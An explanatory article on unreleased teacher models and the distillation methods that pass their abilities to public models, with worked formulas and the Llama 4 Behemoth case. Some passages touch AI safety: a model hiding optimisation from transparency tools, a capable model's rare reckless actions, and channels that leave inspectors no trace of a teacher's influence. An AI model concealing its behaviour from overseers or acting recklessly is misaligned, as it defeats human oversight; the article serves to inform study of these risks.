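# Unreleased teacher models whose capabilities reach the public through distillation

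## What an unreleased teacher model is and why developers keep one

An unreleased teacher model is an AI model that a developer uses to train other models but does not offer to the public. Only the developer and any partners it chooses can use the teacher directly, but the public can use the models it helped train. The best-known example is Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that Meta used to train smaller ones it did release. This matters for safety because a company may withhold a model that it considers too dangerous or does not yet understand, while using text that the model wrote to train a product with millions of users.

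### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might put 95 percent on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

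A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab published in 2026, has 975 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Inkling*. Training sets their values. The training program takes a passage of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Inkling's training used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. This process builds up a set of general patterns, which Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* contrasts with a database that stores text.

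Developers call this long first stage pre-training. The resulting model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training makes it useful to people. Anthropic describes this stage as refining the model with prepared examples, people's feedback and ratings, and training to follow certain principles. Developers also use post-training to build skill, by giving the model maths and coding problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Goedecke (2025), in *Why AI labs offer so many different models*, attributes the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to this method.

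### Teachers and students

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The idea dates from a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Dean recalled that Google had some 300 million images and got the best results from a group of perhaps 50 models, each a specialist in some kind of picture. Running 50 models for every user request was impractical, so the researchers trained a single model to reproduce what the group did.

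An ordinary label on a photograph identifies it only as a dog, while a trained model assigns probabilities to many possible labels. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives the example of an image rated 30 percent dog, 20 percent cat, 5 percent cow and 0.5 percent car. From these numbers, a student model can learn that dogs look rather like cats and hardly at all like cars. Researchers call these probabilities soft targets. In language models, they cover possible next tokens instead of image labels. Developers also use "distillation" more loosely to mean training a student on text that the teacher wrote, which is one form of synthetic data.

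Much of the public argument about distillation concerns outsiders who copy a rival's product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Outsiders have to work through the public product and usually get only the text of its answers. A developer distilling its own model can read every probability the model assigns and generate as much text as its computers allow, even if no customer has ever seen the model. Keeping a model unreleased therefore prevents outsiders from copying it without restricting the developer's own distillation.

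### What "internal" can mean

When a company describes a model as internal, it may mean that the parameters are secret, that outsiders cannot query the model, or, much more strictly, that the model has no influence on any system the public uses. Most leading commercial models are internal only in the first sense, since anyone can pay to query them but nobody outside the company can download them. A teacher model can meet the first two conditions but not the third, which people tend to assume when they hear that a model "never left the building". Its outputs help to set the parameters of a public model.

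*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, documents a case. OpenAI had to name the models that wrote synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, which went on the European market on 3 September 2026. It listed three models already on sale, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In a separate field for other models, including the provider's own models that are not on the market, OpenAI answered that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models", and that these may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other things.

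OpenAI did not name the internal models, give their size or say how much of the data they generated, and "specialized" may well mean small and narrow. The disclosure does establish that internal models helped shape GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable public models of 2026, but it is not evidence that any of them was stronger than Astra.

### Why keep a large model inside?

Cost is the most ordinary reason for not releasing a teacher model. A larger model needs more computation for every token, and users wait longer for it. Dean told Latent Space that frontier models are slower and more expensive than people would like for many uses, and that some of Google's models are internal and "not necessarily meant to be released or served". Goedecke, who builds AI products at GitHub and writes only from public sources, said that across the industry the largest model a company trains is typically too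 big and too expensive to serve, so the company distils cheaper ones from it.

*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google was processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for API customers and was short of computing capacity. On one coding test, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded about as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $2.36 a task compared with $11.84. Few customers will pay five times as much for the same result, even if the larger model is better at other tasks.

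Developers keep some large models internal because they perform worse than expected. Google had expected to release its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, but in early September its website still listed the model as "coming soon". According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Shao relayed, Google had discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on the smaller Flash models. A candidate that fails as a product could still be useful for training other models, though nothing in that account suggests that Google used these candidates that way.

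Developers less often withhold a model because it is dangerous. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a safety report on the model and its decision not to make it generally available. The report, *System Card* (2026), attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at breaking into software. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Defenders could use the same skill to find and fix flaws, so Anthropic gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software. The programme, named Project Glasswing, restricted them to cybersecurity work. A footnote in the report adds that Anthropic's own safety policy did not require these restrictions.

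The restriction did not hold the class of capability back for long, nor did Anthropic intend it to. On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch the requests. Those that touch on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, or on attempts at distillation go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the turn, from a model for which no existing safeguards sufficed to a public version in under three months. (Anthropic then suspended both models from 12 June to 1 July to comply with US export controls,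 according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.)

Anthropic did not say in the June announcement whether Mythos Preview had helped to train Fable 5. The episode is therefore evidence about how long a developer may withhold a dangerous ability, but it is not evidence for or against distillation.

The remaining reason to keep a strong model unreleased is that it may be worth more as a source of training data than as a product. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued this in January 2025 about o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a LessWrong comment quoted by Willison (2025), Branwen wrote that much of the point of such a model is "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". The model works on a hard problem and reaches the right answer after several dead ends. The developer then removes the dead ends and trains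 the next model on the clean solution, so that it learns to reach the answer more directly.

Branwen was guessing from outside, and OpenAI did sell access to o1. The recipe also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy for a program that can be tested but hard for an essay. But developers have now confirmed the general practice. OpenAI tells its users that it increasingly trains on synthetic material made with its own models, and Anthropic lists text generated by other models among the training data of Mythos Preview itself. Dean said more bluntly that Google needs the frontier model in order to distil it into the smaller one. On that view, a company that serves only small models still has good reason to train a huge one as a teacher, even if the huge model would lose money as a product.

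### Studying a powerful model without deploying it

Some safety researchers have seen an opportunity in unreleased models. If a powerful model's danger comes from what it does once people connect it to the world, a developer might train one, learn from it and never deploy it.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version, called "microscope AI". Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits the underlying insight to the researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a model purely to predict a body of data, and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's inner workings, to check that it does nothing except predict. They would then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data. People could use that knowledge to make better decisions without handing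 any decisions to an AI system. Olah compares studying the model to using a telescope, where people learn something about the instrument but the remarkable thing is what they learn about the stars.

Hubinger listed serious difficulties with the plan. It relies on distinguishing prediction from optimisation, by which Hubinger means a search for actions that serve some goal, and there may be no line between the two. A model good enough to answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some such search. Even if the line exists in principle, the tools have to detect that a model has crossed it before the model becomes able to hide this. And human understanding alone may not compete with AI agents that do the work themselves, especially on small decisions too numerous to pay a person to make.

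Some companies use an unreleased model in-house, which is a looser form of the same idea. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to document Mythos Preview and learn from it while developing the next models for general use. Before its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, because it feared the model might damage internal systems.

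The most important difference between distillation and microscope AI is that distillation does not require anyone to understand the teacher's outputs. In Hubinger's scheme, only knowledge that a person has understood leaves the laboratory. Distillation trains another model directly on the teacher's outputs, which makes it quick and cheap but removes the human check on which the proposal depended. The developer can still filter the teacher's text, test the student before release and put classifiers around it.

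The value of those checks depends on whether they have to stop capabilities, dispositions or both. A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone prompts or trains it to do its best, such as finding a flaw in a web browser. Its dispositions are how it tends to behave, including what it refuses, prefers or conceals. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its safety policy, where it asks how a new model's "capabilities and propensities" alter the risks. A model can have a skill that it refuses to use. During training, Anthropic kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, with no safeguards, and used it in some tests for dangerous abilities, where a refusal could otherwise hide a skill. Capabilities and dispositions don't correspond to the two stages of training, because post-training shapes both.

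A developer distils a teacher to pass on its capabilities, so the student will gain some of them by design. The open questions are how much it gains, how soon, and whether the developer can leave out the dangerous part. The developer may not intend to pass on the teacher's dispositions. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by nearly every measure it had, but still reported rare reckless actions, which were worrying because the model was so capable. If a student can pick up such tendencies from its teacher's outputs, it may do so without anyone having chosen to pass them on, and perhaps without anyone having noticed them in the teacher.

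## How a teacher's outputs train a student

What a student learns from a teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer uses. The developer can record the teacher's probabilities for existing text, or collect them while both models are still in training. The developer can also have the teacher write new text, or have the student write and use the teacher only to score the result, either token by token or with one score for the whole attempt. These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher, and most do not require the student to train on text the teacher wrote.

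### Soft targets

Before a language model arrives at its probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with an adjustable temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

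Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures flatten them.

In a toy example, a teacher with a vocabulary of three tokens is given the text "She poured the tea into a" and outputs logits of 4 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 0 for "shoe". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature 2 halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is unchanged, but the probability of "shoe" rises from under 2 percent to 9 percent.

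Training works by reducing a number called the loss. To measure how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$, developers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows quickly when the student gives very little probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. Most developers combine it with the ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the token that really came next in the text:

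$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log q(y)\bigr] + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\bigr)$$

The superscript means that both models' probabilities are taken at temperature $T$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student follows the teacher instead of the real text. The factor $T^2$ is there because raising the temperature weakens the soft term's pull on the student by roughly that amount. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy too. It differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that the student cannot change, so the training is the same.)

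Comparing two students shows what the softer targets add. The first has exactly the teacher's logits. The second has logits of 4, 0 and 2 for "cup", "mug" and "shoe", so it also picks "cup" but rates "shoe" above "mug". If the real next token is "cup", the ordinary loss is 0.14 for both students. At temperature 1, the KL divergence is zero for the first student and 0.20 for the second. At temperature 2, with the factor of 4 included, the penalty for the same mistake rises to 0.62, because the higher temperature gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the unlikely answers.

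Raising the temperature mattered a great deal in the original experiments, on images of handwritten digits, because the teacher almost always gave nearly all the probability to one digit. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a "2" that has one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another "2" the chances may be reversed. Those ratios show which digits each image resembles, but at temperature 1 they barely affect the loss. A small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when trained on the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, close to the large network's 67.

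The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and it got 98.6 percent of them right after the researchers adjusted a single number to correct its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. So when a developer removes a subject from the student's data, the teacher's probabilities for the remaining data may still contain information about it.

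Language models seem to have less need for a raised temperature. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, and Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, both kept it at 1 throughout. This is probably because text is already uncertain enough. Many sentences have several reasonable next words, whereas a clear image of a 2 has one right label. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports a test that fits this explanation, in which a small GPT-2 student learned from a medium-sized GPT-2 teacher trained on the same text. On every subset of the text, the student reached a given loss in fewer steps than an identical model trained without distillation, and it saved the most steps where the next token was hardest to predict.

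The balance between true labels and soft targets in the loss also varies. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft targets. Lu and Liu tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 and found that following the teacher alone was generally worse than mixing in the real text, especially when the teacher was weak. Google nonetheless described a loss that uses only soft targets for its open-weight *Gemma 2* (2024).

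Running a large teacher alongside the student throughout training takes a lot of compute, so developers often run it once and save its probabilities. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that the full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text, with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, would fill 128 petabytes. In their pre-training tests, saving only the 12 most likely tokens at each position left the student worse off than no distillation at all. The truncated targets gave every other token a probability of zero, so the student became overconfident about common tokens and learned nothing about rare ones. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities solved the problem because it makes the targets correct on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, this method matched the results of the full distribution.

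Ghita and Desai got better results from plain truncation, but they trained on reasoning text and judged the student by exam questions. Their teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At 93 percent of positions, the 15 most likely tokens held at least 99 percent of the probability. Students trained on only those 15 did as well on the exam as students trained on the whole vocabulary, although they agreed less with the teacher's full distribution. The method can fail on rare but important tokens. With another model family, students trained on too few tokens per position failed to produce the marker that ends the reasoning and begins the answer.

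Once the probabilities are on disk, the developer no longer needs the teacher and can train a whole family of students from one file. Twelve entries for each of a trillion tokens, at three or four bytes an entry, take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. A company that guards a teacher's parameters has to guard this file as well, since anyone holding it could train a student without access to the teacher.

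Matching probabilities this way is mostly limited to the teacher's developer, since outsiders usually see only the teacher's text. Both models must also share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out. A company distilling its own model can arrange that.

The student's training text can be entirely human-written, in which case someone reading it would find nothing unusual. The teacher contributes the probabilities attached to that text. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) describes a dataset in which each entry holds a question, a correct answer and the teacher's highest probabilities at every position of the answer. An inspector could recognise such a file at once, but no such file exists if the developer computes the probabilities during training and discards them.

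### Codistillation

Saved probabilities usually come from a finished teacher. In codistillation, the teacher is still training.

Codistillation began as a way for peer models to train one another. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained groups of small image-recognition networks that learned from one another's predictions, with no stronger teacher. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) named the method in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* and used it at Google to get around a limit on training speed. Adding computers speeds up the training of one model only up to a point, because the machines have to keep exchanging parameter updates, so they used the extra machines to train a second copy of the model and let the two copies teach each other.

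They reserved the word for models that have the same architecture, train on the same dataset and start learning from each other before any of them has finished. Each model first trains alone for a while, since early predictions are close to useless. After that, the loss for each model has two parts. One measures its error on the real data, and the other measures its disagreement with the average prediction of the other models. With $N$ models, where $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of model $i$ for input $x$, the loss for model $i$ is

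$$L_i = \phi\bigl(y, f_i(x)\bigr) + \psi\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} f_j(x),\; f_i(x)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is the ordinary loss and $\psi$ the distillation loss. The models do not need each other's latest predictions. Each group of machines occasionally loads a saved copy of the other model and computes that model's predictions locally. Predictions that were tens of thousands of updates old still worked in some of the experiments. Old parameter updates would have caused much more trouble, because two networks can compute the same thing with entirely different parameters, whereas a prediction about the next word means the same in both. The method let the researchers fit very large datasets about twice as fast.

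Developers now use "codistillation" more loosely, to include a larger model teaching a smaller one, without learning from it in return, while both are still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) states that the company "codistilled" its public model Llama 4 Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth during pre-training. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token and Maverick 17 billion, and Meta describes Behemoth only as the teacher.

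The timing saves a great deal of computation. A forward pass runs text through a model to get its probabilities. A training step needs a forward pass and then a more expensive backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Behemoth had to do a forward pass on its own training text anyway. If Maverick trains on the same text, the developer can reuse the resulting probabilities as soft targets. Meta said that codistillation spread the cost of these passes for most of the student's data, and that it ran Behemoth separately on the new data it added for the student. (It also used its own loss function, which changed the balance of soft and hard targets as training went on.)

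By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and a full training step takes about six. A forward pass through Behemoth therefore takes about 576 billion operations per token, while training Maverick on that token takes about 102 billion. Computing the targets separately would have required more than five times as many operations as training the student on them.

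Codistillation requires the same access as other soft-target training, and one developer must run both training jobs. In practice, that developer is the company that owns the teacher. A developer that distils from a finished teacher can test it for dangerous abilities before any student learns from it, whereas in codistillation the student absorbs part of the teacher's behaviour before the teacher is finished and can be tested in its final form. Meta, for example, released Maverick for download while its teacher, Behemoth, was still training.

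### Text that the teacher wrote

The most widespread method is also the simplest. The developer gives the teacher a set of prompts, saves its answers and trains the student on them exactly as if people had written them. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only the teacher's text is available, without soft targets, the teacher's distribution at each position collapses to a single token with probability 1. The KL divergence then becomes cross-entropy, the standard loss in ordinary training. In the tea example, the student receives "cup" instead of the probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

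In principle, a student can recover the missing information from repeated samples. If the teacher completed the tea sentence a thousand times, it would write "mug" about 117 times and "shoe" about 16 times, and a student trained on all thousand would learn the proportions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes the general point that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the full distribution. But a student seldom meets the same context twice, so it has to infer the teacher's preferences from single choices in many different contexts, which takes far more text.

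A developer gets more out of each answer when the teacher includes its reasoning trace, the working it produces before the final answer, because a student trained on traces can learn the method as well as the result. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, by plain fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama models on traces from its reasoning model R1, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts. Thinking Machines began its own experiments by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 prompts with reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model.

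A developer's access to its own model differs most from a customer's in the reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body of AI developers, notes that companies typically hide their models' full reasoning from users and that copiers work hard to extract it. The developer has every full trace and can discard those that reach a wrong answer before training a student.

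The same loss works in pre-training. A teacher can write explanations, exercises with solutions or new versions of existing documents, which the developer mixes into the ordinary text. The teacher's text then takes the form of documents rather than answers to prompts. OpenAI's internal models also wrote training text for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI did not say at which stage of training it was used.

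This channel needs only text, so it works between models with different tokenizers and from any model that someone can query. Of the five channels, only this one leaves the teacher's own words in the student's data. An inspector could read those words, search them for dangerous material and perhaps guess from the style that a model wrote them, but would need the developer's records to find out which model.

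A teacher's text contains more than the developer may want the student to learn. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a study of small models that learn to operate websites, distinguishes the decisions in a teacher's text, such as which button to click, from its style, such as phrasing and tone. The student has to learn both, even though only the decisions help with the task. Thinking Machines also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's confident manner without its accuracy.

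A student trained only on good solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's solutions contain only the situations that a strong model gets into. When the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover, and its next step is likely to be worse. Errors then build up over a long answer.

### On-policy distillation

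On-policy distillation deals with that problem by having the student do the writing. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, borrowed the idea from robotics, where a learner acts, an expert labels what should have happened in the situations that the learner actually reached, and the learner trains on those labels. For language models the procedure runs as follows:

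1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, and adjusts the student so that tokens the teacher rates higher become more likely.
4. The improved student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In the form that Thinking Machines uses, the score for the token $y_t$ is

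$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the student wrote before that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +1.4. When the two agree, it is zero.

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write, this score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

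$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Reverse KL is the earlier formula, usually called forward KL, with teacher and student swapped. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher would write. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes a student for writing tokens the teacher would not.

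The difference appears when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations of a context a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. Suppose also that the student can only either give all three continuations equal probability, or give one good continuation 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each.

| Student's behaviour | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
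|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly over all three | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to one good continuation | 1.24 | 0.58 |

A student trained with forward KL spreads its probability, so it keeps both good continuations but writes the bad one a third of the time. With reverse KL, it commits to one good continuation and nearly always gives a good result, but loses the other. Agarwal and colleagues observed this trade-off in real models, where moving towards reverse KL often gave better text with less variety, and found that the best choice depends on the task. The choice of divergence is separate from the choice of which model writes the training text, and their basic on-policy method used forward KL on the student's text. Since then, on-policy training has usually used reverse KL.

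*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways to compute the comparison. The most common, which also needs the fewest resources, uses only the token the student wrote, so the teacher returns one number per position. The second compares the two models on the few tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. The third compares them on the whole vocabulary, which gives a steadier signal but requires storing and moving far more data.

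Even one number per position is much more feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning provides, where a program checks the final answer and returns a single reward. If a 2,000-token solution is wrong, that reward doesn't indicate where the error is, while on-policy distillation returns 2,000 scores. Thinking Machines says that reinforcement learning teaches a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt, while the information from distillation grows with the number of tokens. The company compares reinforcement learning to playing chess with no coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having every move marked from blunder to brilliant.

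In one of its examples, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as simple arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it.

To measure the effect on speed, Thinking Machines trained a model on maths by reinforcement learning, which took 70 updates, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten updates. Since the two models were the same size, the speedup came from the denser feedback.

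In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers distilled the same teacher using a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. The student wrote 5,120 attempts at it, the teacher scored every token, and the student ended up roughly as good as the teacher at competition maths in general. An inspector looking at the dataset for that run would find one harmless question. The rest of what the student learned came from the teacher's scores, which a developer has no need to keep.

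This method also requires little access to the teacher, which only has to return its probability for each token it is given. The teacher can score a whole attempt in one pass, while the student, which takes less compute to run, does the slower work of generating it. But unlike saved soft targets, the scores depend on what the student has just generated, so the teacher has to keep running throughout training.

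The teacher also doesn't have to be large. Hugging Face's review of 2026 models found that several developers train a separate specialist for each field, such as maths or coding, and then combine the specialists' skills in one student through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way. These teachers are usually the same size as the student. The coding company Cursor used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher. A version of the model with a helpful hint in its prompt scored the outputs of a version without the hint, until the second version behaved as if it had the hint too.

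On-policy distillation requires a student that can already write something close to what the teacher would, because the teacher scores only the tokens the student produces. So Thinking Machines first fine-tuned its student on teacher-written text, and Li and colleagues found that the same kind of preparation made training work in runs that otherwise failed. They also found that the scores become less reliable towards the end of long attempts, and that a stronger teacher may fail where a weaker one succeeds if the stronger teacher reasons too differently from the student.

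One revealing experiment used a weaker model to teach a stronger one. The student was a small model that had improved at maths through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was its own earlier version. The student lost everything it had gained. It fell to the same low level when the teacher was a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student on the tests. Training had passed on the larger teacher's habits of reasoning but not its better results.

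Thinking Machines calls the reverse-KL score "unhackable", in the sense that a student can score well only by behaving in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability. This protects against a student that exploits a loophole in its reward, but if the teacher has a bad habit, the student is rewarded for acquiring it.

### The teacher as grader, filter or reward model

A developer can also use the teacher only as a grader. The teacher reads a student's complete attempt and returns a mark. Reinforcement learning then makes all the tokens of a well-marked attempt more likely and those of a poorly marked one less likely, so the student trains on its own writing rather than the teacher's.

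Developers have a model grade the student's answers for qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. Researchers call training on these grades reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Agarwal and colleagues combined it with on-policy distillation to reduce invented content while the student kept learning other skills from a teacher. Their loss had one term for the grade on the whole answer and another for the token-by-token comparison with the teacher. The grader and the teacher can be different models.

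If generating millions of scores with a large teacher costs too much, the developer can collect fewer and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then does the scoring, so the developer can switch off the teacher before the student's training begins. This adds another model between the unreleased teacher and the public student.

As a filter, the teacher decides which existing texts the student will train on. Meta used Llama models as judges to find examples that were too easy for Maverick. It then removed more than half of Maverick's fine-tuning data and left the remaining examples unchanged. Meta did not say which Llama models it used.

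A teacher's verdict on a student's attempt carries very little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, or a two-thousandth of a bit per token for a 2,000-token attempt. A mark out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits. But developers collect enormous numbers of verdicts, so if the teacher tends to give higher marks to confident answers, the student will tend to become confident, although no single mark would reveal that preference.

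A teacher that only grades a student's attempts is poor at passing on skills the student lacks altogether. Reinforcement learning has to start from attempts that at least sometimes succeed, because it can only make existing behaviour more or less common. A teacher that filters training texts can do more, since the texts it selects may teach the student something new, but that knowledge comes from the texts and not from the teacher.

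Using a teacher as a grader can easily turn into training the student on text the teacher wrote. Many graders explain their marks, and a developer can train the student on those explanations. The Frontier Model Forum lists them among the things that copiers try to collect, because they show how the model finds errors and weighs considerations against each other.

A grader can be built from text alone. *SODA* (2026) describes an earlier method, generative adversarial distillation, in which a separate model, the discriminator, gives each answer a single score. The discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student receives only the score, and learns to write answers that the discriminator cannot tell from the teacher's. Outsiders can use this method on a product whose probabilities they cannot see.

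The table below compares the five channels. The last column applies to an inspector who has the student's stored training data but not the developer's code or logs.

| Channel | Access to the teacher | What passes per token | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Its probabilities for existing text, and normally a shared tokenizer | Up to one probability for every token in the vocabulary; often only a dozen or so | Ordinary text, plus the teacher's probabilities if the developer saved them |
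| Codistillation | Its probabilities during its own training, and normally a shared tokenizer | Up to one probability for every token in the vocabulary | Ordinary text that both models trained on, plus any saved probabilities |
| Teacher-written text | The text alone, with reasoning traces where available | One chosen token | All of the teacher's text, perhaps with no label to identify the model |
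| On-policy distillation | Its probability for each token that the student wrote, throughout training | One number, or more if the developer compares several tokens | The prompts; the student's attempts and their scores only if the developer kept them |
| Grader, filter or reward model | A mark, a ranking or a decision to keep or drop a text | A small fraction of a bit | Prompts or selected texts, with nothing written by the teacher |

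## Public models known to have learned from unreleased ones

Most ways of using a teacher leave none of its words in the student's training data, so outsiders usually learn about an unreleased teacher only when the developer mentions it. Meta advertised its teacher, and DeepSeek described its own in a technical report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written a sentence or two on a form that European law requires. For a few other models, the only evidence is a press report, which the company denied in the best-known case.

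### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It released two models for download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters to process each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | About 40 trillion | Released April 2025 |
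| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | About 22 trillion | Released April 2025 |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | More than 30 trillion | Never released |

Behemoth, the teacher, took far more computation to train than its students, Scout and Maverick. Its pre-training took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token and that it saw the whole 30-trillion-token mixture. Scout and Maverick together took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth as much. The 7.38 million GPU hours that Meta reported for training Llama 4 cover only the two students and leave out the much larger Behemoth run that helped shape Maverick.

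There is good evidence that Behemoth taught Maverick, but only a line of marketing suggests that it also taught Scout. In the highlights at the top of its announcement, Meta calls both models its best yet "thanks to distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth". The technical passage further down names only Maverick. It describes the codistillation, with its shared forward passes and shifting balance of soft and hard targets, and includes no similar account for Scout. Scout may have learned from Behemoth in some other way, such as by training on text that Behemoth wrote, or the highlights may be imprecise.

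Meta also wrote that codistillation from Behemoth brought "substantial quality improvements" to Maverick, but its announcement gives no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so readers can't tell from it how much Behemoth helped.

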